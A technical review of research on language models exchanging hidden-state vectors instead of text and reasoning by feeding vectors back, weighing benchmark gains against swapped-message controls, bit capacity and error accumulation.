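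When both models saw the question, dense communication beat text by 6 to 22 points on MATH-500. With Qwen3-8B as sender and Qwen3-4B as receiver, it scored 81.6% even when the receiver didn't see the question, while text scored 63.2% when the receiver did see it. Dense communication also used about a fifth of the computation. These large gains came on the kinds of tasks the networks had trained on. On MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the MMLU exam questions, text did better for all six pairs of models when both saw the question, and on MedQA's medical questions, for five of the six.

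### Swapping the message

A higher score doesn't show that the receiver used the message. Wu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Draft-KV*, therefore tested each receiver with the right message, with a message made for another question, and with none. From the three accuracies they calculate

$$G = A_{\text{right}} - A_{\text{none}}, \qquad P = A_{\text{right}} - A_{\text{wrong}}$$

The system gain, $G$, is the benefit of having the whole system. The pairing gain, $P$, is the benefit of getting the right message instead of a mismatched one.

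With the same two small models, C2C had a system gain of 12.29 points on MMLU-Redux and a pairing gain of −0.47, so unrelated messages worked slightly better. On ARC-Challenge, C2C had a system gain of 15.44 points and a pairing gain of 0.42, while LatentMAS had gains of 4.86 and 0.60. The pairing gain never exceeded 0.60 points in the five combinations of method and dataset that Wu and colleagues tested this way. They also trained four C2C fusers of their own, in case the published one was unusual. The pairing gain was statistically indistinguishable from zero in 13 of 20 tests and within a few points of zero in the other seven.

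A trained interface can raise scores without conveying content because it gives the receiver extra weights. C2C's fuser takes both the sender's and the receiver's caches as input and learns from examples of good answers, so it can learn corrections that depend only on the receiver's cache. One such correction might make the receiver favour an answer letter at the point where the answer is scored. When Wu and colleagues averaged the fuser's output over five unrelated messages, which blurs most of their content, the receiver kept 93 to 96% of its accuracy.

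Khare's baseline scores suggest the same explanation. There, Qwen3-0.6B on its own scored 43.3% on MMLU-Redux, 52.7% on ARC-Challenge and 53.6% on OpenBookQA, another set of science questions. In Wu and colleagues' tests, the same model scored 42.9%, 54.5% and 52.6% with C2C, and 12 to 15 points lower without it. Both set-ups took the model's highest-scoring letter as its answer, so some other difference, perhaps the wording of the prompt, seems to raise this model's scores about as much as C2C does.

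If an interface conveyed the sender's knowledge, a stronger sender should help the receiver more. Wu and colleagues tested C2C on MMLU-Redux with senders from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. From the smallest sender to the largest, the senders' own accuracy rose by 29.9 points, but the receiver's rose by only 3.5. Rossi, Raghunath and Wu replaced C2C's 956-megabyte fuser with a 13-megabyte one and got slightly higher average accuracy. This result is less surprising if the fuser has little content to translate.

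Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, ran a larger test of LatentMAS with Qwen3 models of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. On three standard benchmarks, the pairing gain ranged from −0.44 to 1.52 points. In all seven combinations of model and benchmark, they statistically ruled out an effect as large as 2.8 points, the smaller of the average gains over text reported for LatentMAS. They also show why a blank message is a poor control. On MedQA, setting every number in the cache to zero lowered the receiver's score by 14.7 points, while substituting the cache for another question lowered it by 0.4. The receiver evidently needs a normal-looking cache there, but any normal-looking cache works about as well.

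### A system that passes the test

In Wu and colleagues' own interface, Draft-KV, the sender writes a draft answer and passes on the keys and values from the draft's positions. Trained linear maps convert them for four of the receiver's layers, and the receiver reads them through a separate attention branch. In training, the receiver first copies out text from the sender's states, then answers questions, with a penalty if a wrong message does much more harm than no message. The interface has 1.05 million parameters, about 1/350 as many as C2C.

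With Draft-KV, Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 78.04% on MMLU-Redux when it received the right message from Qwen3-8B, 36.40% with a wrong message and 37.45% with none. A stronger sender helped, as the receiver scored only 46.11% when the sender was Qwen3-0.6B. In the 35 settings where both models saw the same question, the system gain averaged 24 points and the pairing gain 26.

A large pairing gain can also arise because wrong messages do harm. The definitions imply

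$$P = G + (A_{\text{none}} - A_{\text{wrong}})$$

so the pairing gain is the system gain plus the damage from a wrong message. In Draft-KV the damage averaged only 1.4 points. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) gives a contrasting case, with models that refine many tokens at once instead of writing from left to right. On QASC, where a science question requires combining two facts, the right message raised accuracy from 72.6% to 80.8%, and a wrong one lowered it to 46.8%. Of the pairing gain of 34.0 points, 25.8 are damage and 8.2 are benefit. The damage does show that the receiver reads its messages, but the benefit is the better measure of their value.

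Draft-KV also beat the same draft sent as text in 33 of the 35 settings, by 5.85 points on average over all 35. This is among the best evidence for vectors, since both messages come from the same draft. But it doesn't show that the text omitted something. With Qwen3-8B as sender, the text version scored 72.05% on MMLU-Redux, although 75.04% of the sender's drafts were right. The sender was instructed to end with its chosen option in full, so a receiver that copied that choice would have matched the sender's score. The small receiver used the text poorly, and the researchers had trained the interface but hadn't trained the receiver to use text.

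This explanation accounts less well for Draft-KV's three-point lead over the sender. On ARC-Challenge, the receiver corrected 24.1% of the sender's wrong answers and changed only 1.1% of the sender's right answers to wrong ones. The hidden states behind a draft may contain information that is missing from its text, such as whether the sender gave two options similar probabilities.

### When the sender knows something the receiver doesn't

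In most of these tests, the receiver could have answered alone, so ignoring the message would have had little effect on its accuracy. Cheng and colleagues ran a test in which the receiver needed the message. They gave the sender a list of four made-up names, each with a made-up code word, and asked the receiver which name went with a given code word. The receiver could learn this only from the cache. With LatentMAS, Qwen3-8B answered all 1,500 questions correctly. When the sender had read a list that didn't contain the answer, accuracy was 24%, about the same as guessing. When the receiver got the cache for another question, nearly two-thirds of its answers were correct for that other question.

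The same system that showed almost no pairing gain on benchmarks conveyed the private facts perfectly. Text worked equally well for Qwen3-8B, which also answered every question when the list was in its prompt. Mistral-Nemo-12B did worse with the cache, scoring 84 to 86% compared with nearly 100% with text. Picking one of four names takes only 2 bits, so the task tests whether content arrives but doesn't measure how much the channel can carry.

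Two other systems did much worse on this task. C2C, tested with larger models (Qwen2.5-7B sending to Qwen3-8B), scored 23.0% with the right message and 22.7% with a wrong one. KVComm, which sends the cache of only some layers, scored 31.6% with the right message and 22.6% with a wrong one. A model that needs another model's information therefore may not benefit from its vectors if the interface can't deliver that information. C2C is meant for two models that read the same prompt, so this test is outside its normal use.

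Results on ordinary documents are mixed. Wu and colleagues used questions from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA, which require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and split the evidence between the sender and the receiver. The vector method, Draft-KV, beat text in all 14 settings, by 6.41 points on average. But in six settings the receiver did better with no message, mostly when the sender was a small model. The average system gain was only 2.5 points, and a wrong message lowered accuracy by 11 points.

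LCF-X, the version of *Latent Cache Flow* for models with different contexts, reduces the sender's cache to a fixed-size summary. On HotpotQA, each model read five of ten paragraphs. The receiver gave exactly the right answer 14.5% of the time alone, 20.5% with a text message of up to 200 tokens, and 25.3% with LCF-X. With all ten paragraphs in its prompt, it was right only 16.8% of the time. A summary of five paragraphs can't contain more evidence than the paragraphs themselves, so some of LCF-X's gain must come from its training on about 70,000 HotpotQA questions. Rossi, Raghunath and Wu acknowledge that they can't fully separate information transfer from task adaptation.

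Chen and colleagues' test with three agents has the same problem. Two senders each read one supporting document before the question was asked, and a third model answered it. Dense communication gave exactly the right answer 56.0% of the time, compared with 23.8% when the senders forwarded their complete documents as text. A single model with all the documents in one prompt scored 35.9%. The last two set-ups used the same documents but differed by 12 points, so presentation alone matters a great deal. Only the latent interface was trained on the task, and that training could matter at least as much.

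Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models*, tested their system XKV with every pairing of three small models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. Averaged over five datasets with split evidence, XKV scored 52.4, compared with 48.9 for text. The main results include no swapped messages, but they show how much the sender matters. With Llama-3.2-3B as receiver, XKV scored 62.7 with the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen as sender and 62.0 with another Llama-3.2-3B. With text, replacing the Qwen sender with the Llama one raised the score from 56.3 to 59.4. XKV's score depended almost entirely on the receiver, which could mean that the interface mainly adapted the receiver to the task, or that a small model encodes a paragraph well enough for another model to use.

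The table gives accuracy in percent. For LatentMAS, the last column shows the result with every number in the cache set to zero.

| System and receiver | Test | Right message | Message for another question | No message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C2C, Qwen3-0.6B | MMLU-Redux | 42.9 | 43.4 | 30.6 |
| LatentMAS, Qwen3-8B | MedQA | 75.2 | 74.8 | 60.5 |
| LatentMAS, Qwen3-8B | private names and code words | 100 | 11.1 | 1.8 |
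| Draft-KV, Qwen2.5-0.5B | MMLU-Redux | 78.0 | 36.4 | 37.5 |
| Draft-KV, Qwen2.5-0.5B | HotpotQA with split evidence | 42.5 | 15.1 | 32.3 |
| Interlat, Llama-3.1-8B | ALFWorld tasks in unfamiliar rooms | 70.9 | 63.4 | 58.4 |
| Diffusion-model agents | QASC | 80.8 | 46.8 | 72.6 |

### Which part of the sender's state is worth sending?

Draft-KV works because it sends states from the sender's answer. With Qwen3-1.7B as sender, when Wu and colleagues sent states from the question instead, accuracy on ARC-Challenge fell from 83.5% to 49.8% and the pairing gain fell from 45.9 points to 0.2. The sender's encoding of the question was of little use because the receiver already had the question, but the receiver couldn't easily have produced the sender's attempt at an answer.

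Chen and colleagues found a similar dependence on what the receiver has already seen. They passed caches between two copies of Qwen3-4B and set most of the cache's 288 groups of keys and values to zero. When the receiver could see the question, keeping 10 groups gave 88.3% accuracy on GSM8K, compared with 91.7% for the full cache. Ten groups chosen at random did about as well as the ten that seemed most important, so the receiver was probably answering largely on its own. When it couldn't see the question, accuracy stayed low even with 150 groups.

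CacheBack, the method of Rossi, Raghunath and colleagues, selects positions instead. The receiver sends its question to the sender, which scores each position $t$ in its documents as

$$S_t = Q_t\,C_t^2$$

$Q_t$ is the average attention that the question's tokens pay to the position, and $C_t$ is larger if most of that attention comes from a few of those tokens. Without $C_t$, a position that answers one part of the question could rank below one vaguely related to all of it. In tests on FanOutQA, whose questions require facts from many Wikipedia pages, three senders each read at least 40,000 tokens. Qwen3-8B answered 55.3% of the questions correctly when a quarter of the positions were kept, compared with 40.7% with text messages. When a sixteenth were kept, accuracy fell from 46% to 23% if the senders used an unrelated question to select them.

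Sending more vectors doesn't always improve accuracy. In *Recursive Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents pass each other a chosen number of latent reasoning steps. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 83.3% with no steps to 86.8% with 64, but was 86.7% with 128, even though doubling the steps doubled the message's raw capacity.

### Time, computation and omitted information

Papers on latent communication often credit vectors with three advantages at once: they save the sender the time of generating text, spare the receiver computation that the sender has already done, and may contain information that the text would have left out.

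Saved generation time is the best established of these. In the CacheBack experiments, three Qwen3-8B senders needed a median of 73 seconds to write their messages for one question. Khare averaged the caches of two models, and Qwen3-4B then produced its first token after 0.12 seconds, compared with 1.47 seconds when it waited for a one-sentence hint from Qwen3-8B. The complete answer took 2.6 seconds instead of 3.9, so the twelvefold speed-up applies only to the first token. A message about the wrong question would arrive just as quickly, so the speed-up doesn't show that the message contains useful information. Draft-KV doesn't save this time, because its sender has to write the draft first.

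The saving in computation is clearest when the receiver is a copy of the sender and would otherwise read the same text, as in Cheng and colleagues' test with the list of names. Qwen3-8B was equally accurate with the cache and with the text, but with the cache it didn't have to process the list. C2C doesn't save this computation, because its receiver has to process the whole prompt anyway.

A sender can also do computation that the receiver can't. Khare's averaging needs no training, so its gains can't come from a trained interface. It raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on OpenBookQA from 78.0% to 86.6%, above the 85.0% of Qwen3-8B, which supplied the other cache. Khare chose the mixing proportion with the best test score, which slightly inflates the result, and didn't try caches from other questions. Text can also convey most of the benefit of a larger sender. When Wu and colleagues replaced a 0.6-billion-parameter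 sender with an 8-billion-parameter one, the average gain from communication rose by 32.6 points with Draft-KV and by 30.2 points with text.

An experiment can show that text omits information only if it sends the same message as vectors and as text to equally trained receivers. Draft-KV and Interlat send the same message in both forms, but their receivers are not equally trained. CacheBack tests for omission more directly by measuring how much of the required evidence each message contained. With Qwen3-8B, the selected positions contained 95.8% of it and the text contained 89.5%. But the senders had written summaries, and a longer text could have included the missing facts. CacheBack can also send most of its selected positions as token IDs for the receiver to process, in which case the message is a set of excerpts from the documents, apart from the sender's latent reasoning steps.

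### Unequal numbers of bits

In all these comparisons, the vectors contain many more bits than the text. *StateBridge* calculates that a text message of 64 tokens carries at most 1,101 bits, or 17.2 per token. In Draft-KV with Qwen2.5-0.5B as receiver, each token of the draft arrives as 1,024 numbers, with 128 for the keys and 128 for the values at each of four layers. At 16 bits per number, that is 16,384 bits, about 950 times as many as the token itself can carry. Draft-KV's advantage, averaged over all its model pairs, is 5.85 points.

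LCF-X has a much smaller ratio. Everything it takes from the sender passes through 128 numbers in each of 28 layers, or 57,344 bits in total, about 17 times the 3,440 bits of a 200-token message. The same number of bits could hold about 3,300 tokens of text, more than the 2,048-token input limit in LCF-X's training, so forwarding the sender's five paragraphs word for word would take fewer bits than the vectors. The receiver that read all ten paragraphs, including those five, still scored 8.5 points lower than LCF-X, but it had no training on the task. A fair test would train a text-reading receiver on the same questions as the interface and limit both messages to the same number of bits.

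## Does feeding vectors back help a model reason?

A model that feeds its own vectors back avoids one difficulty of latent communication, because sender and receiver have the same weights. The vectors add no Shannon information to the prompt, so any benefit must come from saved computation. Experiments show some benefit, but much less than one would expect from the raw ratio of 3,860. Fed-back vectors beat written reasoning on synthetic search problems, though mostly for reasons unrelated to what the vectors contain. On school mathematics, they can match written reasoning in very small models but usually do worse in larger ones.

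### Two ways to skip the draw

The best-known design is Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", which Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) introduced at Meta in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*. In Coconut's latent mode, the last hidden state takes the place of the sampled token's embedding as the next input:

$$e_{t+1} = h_t^L$$

The model can take its hidden states as inputs without converting them because they have the same width as its embeddings. A special token after the question switches latent mode on. After a fixed number of vectors, another token switches it off, and the model writes its answer as text.

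Soft Thinking, a method from 2025, feeds back a soft embedding, the probability-weighted mixture of token embeddings. Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach point out in *The Illusion of Superposition?* (2026) that this needs no training, since the mixture is made of embeddings the model already takes as input. Coconut needs training because a pretrained model has never received its own final hidden states as input.

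Hao and colleagues train it in stages, starting with complete written solutions. At stage $k$, vectors replace the first $k$ written steps. The loss covers only the remaining text, so the vectors have to help predict that text but don't have to reproduce the missing steps.

### What Coconut gained

Hao and colleagues tested Coconut with the 124-million-parameter GPT-2. Besides GSM8K, they used ProsQA, a set of puzzles about made-up concepts. A puzzle might say that every dax is a wug, every dax is a zug and every wug is a blicket, then ask whether Rex, a dax, is a blicket or a gorple. The model has to find a path through a graph that also contains dead ends.

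| Version of GPT-2 | GSM8K accuracy (%) | ProsQA accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 42.9 | 77.5 |
| Coconut | 34.1 | 97.0 |
| Same stages, with a fixed "pause" token in place of each vector | 24.1 | 96.6 |
| Same stages, with nothing in place of the removed steps | 21.6 | 95.5 |
| Coconut without the stages | 14.4 | 76.1 |
| Trained on questions and answers only | 16.5 | 76.7 |

Coconut beats written reasoning on ProsQA by almost 20 points, but so does the version with pause tokens. A pause token is the same for every question and carries nothing from one pass to the next, so nearly all of the gain must come from training in stages.

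On GSM8K, Coconut scores ten points higher than the pause tokens, which suggests that carrying results from late layers back to the first layer helps with arithmetic. But it scores nearly nine points lower than written reasoning. The written solutions average 25 tokens, including the answer, and 25 tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary can hold at most 390 bits. Coconut's six vectors of 768 numbers have a raw capacity of 73,728 bits, about 190 times as many.

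### Does the model use the vectors?

In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) trained their own versions of Coconut and removed the vectors at test time. Accuracy barely changed on the graph puzzles, from 98.0% to 97.8%, but fell from 35.7% to 7.7% on arithmetic. They did the same with CODI, a related method that trains the model to imitate the hidden states of a copy that reasons in writing. CODI scored 41.8% on arithmetic with its vectors and 25.6% without them, compared with 41.9% for written reasoning.

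Removing the vectors exaggerates how much they contribute, because it also puts the model in a situation it wasn't trained for. Without its vectors, Coconut scored 7.7%, well below the 16.5% that Hao and colleagues measured for a GPT-2 that never learned to reason in steps. One variant that Aswal and colleagues trained with the stages mixed at random even improved from 30.8% to 39.1% when they removed its vectors.

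In a better test, Aswal and colleagues saved the hidden states at the vector positions while a model solved one problem, then inserted them into a run on a different problem. This shifted the output of Coconut and CODI strongly towards the first problem's answer in arithmetic, but had almost no effect on the graph puzzles. So the models use the content of the vectors in arithmetic, where there are intermediate results to carry forward.

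Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found the same lack of effect on ProsQA in four fine-tuned models of up to 1.7 billion parameters, where removing the vectors lowered the score by at most one point. When they decoded the hidden states at each step, the final answer already ranked above all the intermediate nodes at the first step. The models had apparently learned to solve the puzzle in a single pass and then copy the answer through the remaining steps.

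### Several branches in one vector

The main theoretical argument for feeding vectors back is that one vector can hold several lines of search at once, while a token represents only one. Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025) proved a version of this in *Reasoning by Superposition* for the task of finding which of two nodes in a graph is reachable from a starting node.

Suppose A leads to B and C, B leads to D, and C leads to E, while a separate arrow leads from X to Y. The question is whether E or Y is reachable from A. A model that writes one node at a time may choose B, reach the dead end at D and have to go back. In the construction of Zhu and colleagues, the vector after $c$ steps is the sum of the embeddings $u_v$ of all nodes within $c$ steps of A, scaled to length 1:

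$$t_0 = u_A, \qquad t_1 = \frac{u_A+u_B+u_C}{\sqrt{3}}, \qquad t_2 = \frac{u_A+u_B+u_C+u_D+u_E}{\sqrt{5}}$$

If the embeddings are perpendicular, $t_2$ has an inner product of 0.45 with $u_E$ and 0 with $u_Y$, so the model answers E.

Two layers are enough for each step. The first gathers each arrow's start and end nodes into one position. In the second, the current vector attends to all arrows that start at a node it contains and adds their end nodes to the sum. A feedforward block then removes components with very small weights and gives the rest equal weight. The number of steps needed is the graph's diameter (the length of the longest of the shortest paths between its nodes). The best known method for a fixed-depth transformer that writes tokens needs on the order of $n^2$ steps for $n$ nodes, but Zhu and colleagues haven't proved that a faster one is impossible.

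The search doesn't always need more capacity than a token has. Specifying which of seven nodes are reachable takes at most 7 bits, less than half a token's capacity. But the vocabulary has no token for each possible set of nodes, so a model reasoning in text has to list the nodes one by one. With 1,000 nodes, the set can take up to 1,000 bits, or 59 tokens at full capacity, so the width of the vector would matter.

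Small models can learn this kind of search. Zhu and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer from scratch on a subset of ProsQA, and it solved nearly every puzzle with fed-back vectors. With written reasoning, the two-layer model solved about 75% and a 12-layer model solved 83%. The vectors were closest to the embeddings of reachable nodes, even though training had shown the model only one correct path per puzzle. *Emergence of Superposition* (2025) analyses how gradient descent can produce this behaviour in a simplified two-layer model.

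Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also found signs of parallel search in models trained from scratch, and removing the vectors from their two-layer model cut accuracy from 94.5% to 13.8%. Guessing between the two candidates would give 50%, so the model must mostly have named some other node, probably because it was trained to name the first node on the path after one vector, the second after two, and so on. Width mattered more than depth. With about 15 million parameters each, a two-layer model with 768 numbers per vector scored 96.0%, and a 12-layer model with 320 scored 72.4%.

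There is much less evidence for parallel search in pretrained models. Hao and colleagues reported that Coconut spread its probability over several nodes after the first vector and then narrowed it down. In one puzzle, the model first gave its highest probability, 0.33, to "lempus", but at the next step it gave 0.87 to a concept on a different branch. Aswal and colleagues saw the same overall pattern in a model that uses pause tokens and feeds no vectors back, so the pattern is weak evidence that the fed-back vectors carry out the search.

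Soft Thinking seems to hold even less in parallel. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues took QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, and replaced some of its mixtures with the embedding of the most probable token. The resulting hidden states had an average cosine similarity of 0.996 with the originals. One reason is that the mixtures contained only 0.26 bits of uncertainty on average. Pretraining also seems to teach models to settle on one token. When the researchers gave Pythia-1B equal mixtures of random tokens, its output still became confident in the last layers, and this tendency grew steadily during pretraining.

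### Earlier facts can fade

A vector that holds the latest result may no longer hold earlier ones. *Why limit the Residual Stream to Layers and not Tokens?* (Farhan, Chaudary and colleagues, ICML 2026) reports that the original Coconut has lost 87% of the information about intermediate facts by the sixth pass. How that percentage translates into bits is unclear. Coconut gave exactly the right answer to 10.4% of HotpotQA questions, compared with 11.0% for written reasoning. On GSM8K, it got worse as vectors replaced more of the written steps.

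Farhan and colleagues attribute the loss to each pass overwriting the previous hidden state. That can't be the whole explanation, since Coconut's earlier vectors stay in the context and later passes can attend to their cache entries. The model may not learn to retrieve them. Adding a separate memory, with learned gates that control what it stores and discards, raised accuracy by 2.6 points on GSM8K, 3.6 on HotpotQA and 4.0 on ProsQA, with 1.41% more parameters. All these results come from GPT-2 with one training run per dataset, so the difference between 10.4% and 11.0% could easily be due to chance.

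### Results in larger models

Fan, Svete and Lee (2026) report in *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* that earlier latent reasoning methods fall behind written reasoning in models above a billion parameters, and that the gap widens with model size.

LOTUS places a fixed block of positions after the question and runs the whole block through the model several times, adding the previous output to the input each time. With the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, it comes within one point of written reasoning on GSM8K. Its reasoning phase is 2.5 times faster than writing short mathematical expressions and 6.9 times faster than writing full sentences.

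LOTUS trains each vector in the block to predict one particular token of a written solution, although the vector could hold more than that. Its speed comes from working on all positions at once. LOTUS, the most successful of these methods, therefore gains little from the extra capacity of vectors, and people can read most of its reasoning steps by decoding the vectors into tokens.

Soft tokens have worked best as a training aid. *Multiplex Thinking* (2026) points out that Soft Thinking always produces the same mixture for the same context, which makes it unsuitable for reinforcement learning, where a model has to try different paths. *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (Butt, Kwiatkowski et al., 2025) solved this by adding random noise, about a third as large as a typical embedding, to each mixture.

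They trained the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K and then tested it on MATH-500:

| Training on GSM8K | MATH-500, one answer (%) | MATH-500, at least one of 32 answers correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.4 | 79.8 |
| Ordinary tokens | 20.2 | 45.4 |
| Nearly pure single tokens plus noise | 44.6 | 83.1 |
| Mixtures plus noise | 44.7 | 83.9 |

Training with ordinary tokens did serious damage here, but both noisy methods avoided it. Mixing tokens added almost nothing to the effect of noise alone, so the benefit probably doesn't come from carrying several options in one vector. All the models in the table generated ordinary tokens when tested, which generally gave the best results whatever the training method. *Learning to Reason with Mixture of Tokens* (2025) likewise uses mixtures mainly in training and ordinary tokens afterwards.

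### Does rounding to a token protect the reasoning?

Sampling discards most of what a hidden state contains, but it also discards small errors. Similarly, a digital telephone relay reads each incoming pulse as a 0 or a 1 and sends out a clean copy, which removes slight noise. An analogue amplifier passes the noise on, and the next stretch of line adds more.

Zou, Xiong and Liu (2026) formalize this argument in *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought*. If an error in the hidden state is too small to change which token has the highest score, greedy decoding produces the same token and the next step starts from a clean embedding. With fed-back vectors, the error stays. Suppose each step adds random noise with an expected squared size of $\sigma^2$ and multiplies existing errors by at most $L$. After $M$ steps, the expected squared error is at most

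$$\left(1 + L^2 + L^4 + \dots + L^{2(M-1)}\right)\sigma^2$$

Zou and colleagues state this as an equality, but since $L$ is a maximum it gives only an upper limit. The limit depends heavily on $L$:

| $L$ | Multiple of $\sigma^2$ after 6 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3.8 | 5.3 |
| 1 | 6 | 100 |
| 1.1 | 10.2 | about 900 million |

Changing the batch size moved Llama-3.1-8B's hidden state by 1.3% of its length. If every step added an error of that size, the total after 100 steps could reach 13% with $L = 1$, but only 3% with $L = 0.9$. With $L = 1.1$, the error could become much larger than the hidden state itself.

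When Zou and colleagues added noise to GPT-2's hidden states, written reasoning was unaffected until the noise passed a threshold, while Coconut's accuracy fell with even a little noise. Coconut tolerated noise better on ProsQA than on GSM8K, where a slightly wrong vector can produce a wrong number.

Transformers already compute through many layers without rounding to a token (32 in Llama-3.1-8B), which is one argument against the concern that errors accumulate when vectors are fed back. Quanta Magazine describes a model from Tom Goldstein's group at the University of Maryland that reuses four of its eight layers up to 25 times, for a total of 104 layers in a row. It answered about 28% of elementary mathematics problems correctly, compared with 4% for a model twice its size. Coconut's six vectors take GPT-2 through only 84 layers, including the pass that starts the answer. Accumulated error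 is therefore a doubtful explanation for Coconut's low score on GSM8K, especially since CODI, which uses the same base model, matches written reasoning. This argument is weaker for long reasoning, because 1,000 fed-back vectors would take Llama-3.1-8B through 32,000 layers.

Training might also teach a model to correct errors. Shrinking every difference between vectors would erase the message along with the noise. With $L = 0.9$, a fact stored in the first vector would fade by a factor of over 37,000 in 100 steps, unless the model could look it up in the cache. A relay avoids this by restoring each signal to the nearest of several fixed values. The feedforward block in Zhu and colleagues' construction does the same for every node, setting small weights to zero and making the rest equal. In principle, a model could remove noise from its vectors and still pass on many more bits than a token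 holds. It is still unknown whether large models can learn to do this over hundreds of steps.

Sampling also introduces errors. If each of 100 tokens has a 1% chance of being a harmful mistake, the chance of at least one is 63%. Zou and colleagues' proof excludes such mistakes because it considers only errors too small to change the token. In Butt and colleagues' tests, the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B, before further training, solved 82.6% of GSM8K problems with greedy decoding but only 64.9% when sampling at temperature 1. Reinforcement learning with ordinary tokens reduced this gap to half a point, at 81.2% and 80.7%. A wrong token also stays in the text, where the model can detect it and backtrack, while a small error spread over thousands of numbers is harder to locate.

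### Vectors cost more to learn

Text has a large advantage in training. The whole text is known beforehand, so a transformer can learn to predict every token in a single parallel pass. With fed-back vectors, each input depends on the output of the previous pass. Coconut needs $n+1$ sequential passes to train on $n$ vectors, so a chain of 1,000 vectors would take 1,001 passes, while a written solution of 1,000 tokens takes one. Training also requires tracing errors back through all those passes, and Butt and colleagues cite this extra computation as the reason Coconut stopped at six vectors.

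Their noisy soft tokens avoid most of it. Once the model has generated a chain, the noisy vectors are fixed, just as sampled tokens are, so the update can treat them as known inputs. This works for reinforcement learning, where the model already has to generate its attempts one step at a time, but it doesn't help with pretraining, which depends on processing enormous amounts of text in parallel.

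People have also written down a vast amount of reasoning in words, and no comparable collection of vectors exists. Coconut, CODI and LOTUS all learn from written solutions. Without gradual training on these solutions, Coconut did no better than a model that answered directly. Zou and colleagues offer a proof that such gradual training is necessary, but the proof assumes that the vectors a model produces without guidance are worse than ideal ones, which is much of what needs explaining.

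Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), of Google DeepMind, argue in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* that models need some form of feedback despite its drawbacks. In one of their examples, Fred takes the day off, packs his fishing pole and drives to the bank. A model may not identify this as a river bank until its middle layers, and its early layers can't use that result when they process later tokens. Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended footwear for a river bank, then wrote that Fred would probably find a cash machine there. Mozer and colleagues consider it wasteful for a model to write out every such inference. They suggest pretraining an ordinary transformer in parallel and adding feedback late in training, or feeding information back once per sentence or block of text instead of at every token.

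### Do leading models feed vectors back?

As of early December 2026, no leading AI company has announced a model that reasons by feeding vectors back instead of generating text. Open-weight models such as Llama-3.1-8B and gpt-oss-120b sample ordinary tokens, which anyone can check in the published code. Mozer and colleagues describe frontier models as increasingly reliant on intermediate "thinking" and treat recurrent designs as a research direction. Hao told Quanta Magazine in 2025 that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic were unlikely to switch soon, because they had invested heavily in existing designs and would have to rebuild much of them. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the full architectures of their strongest models, so outsiders can't rule out that one of them already feeds vectors back.
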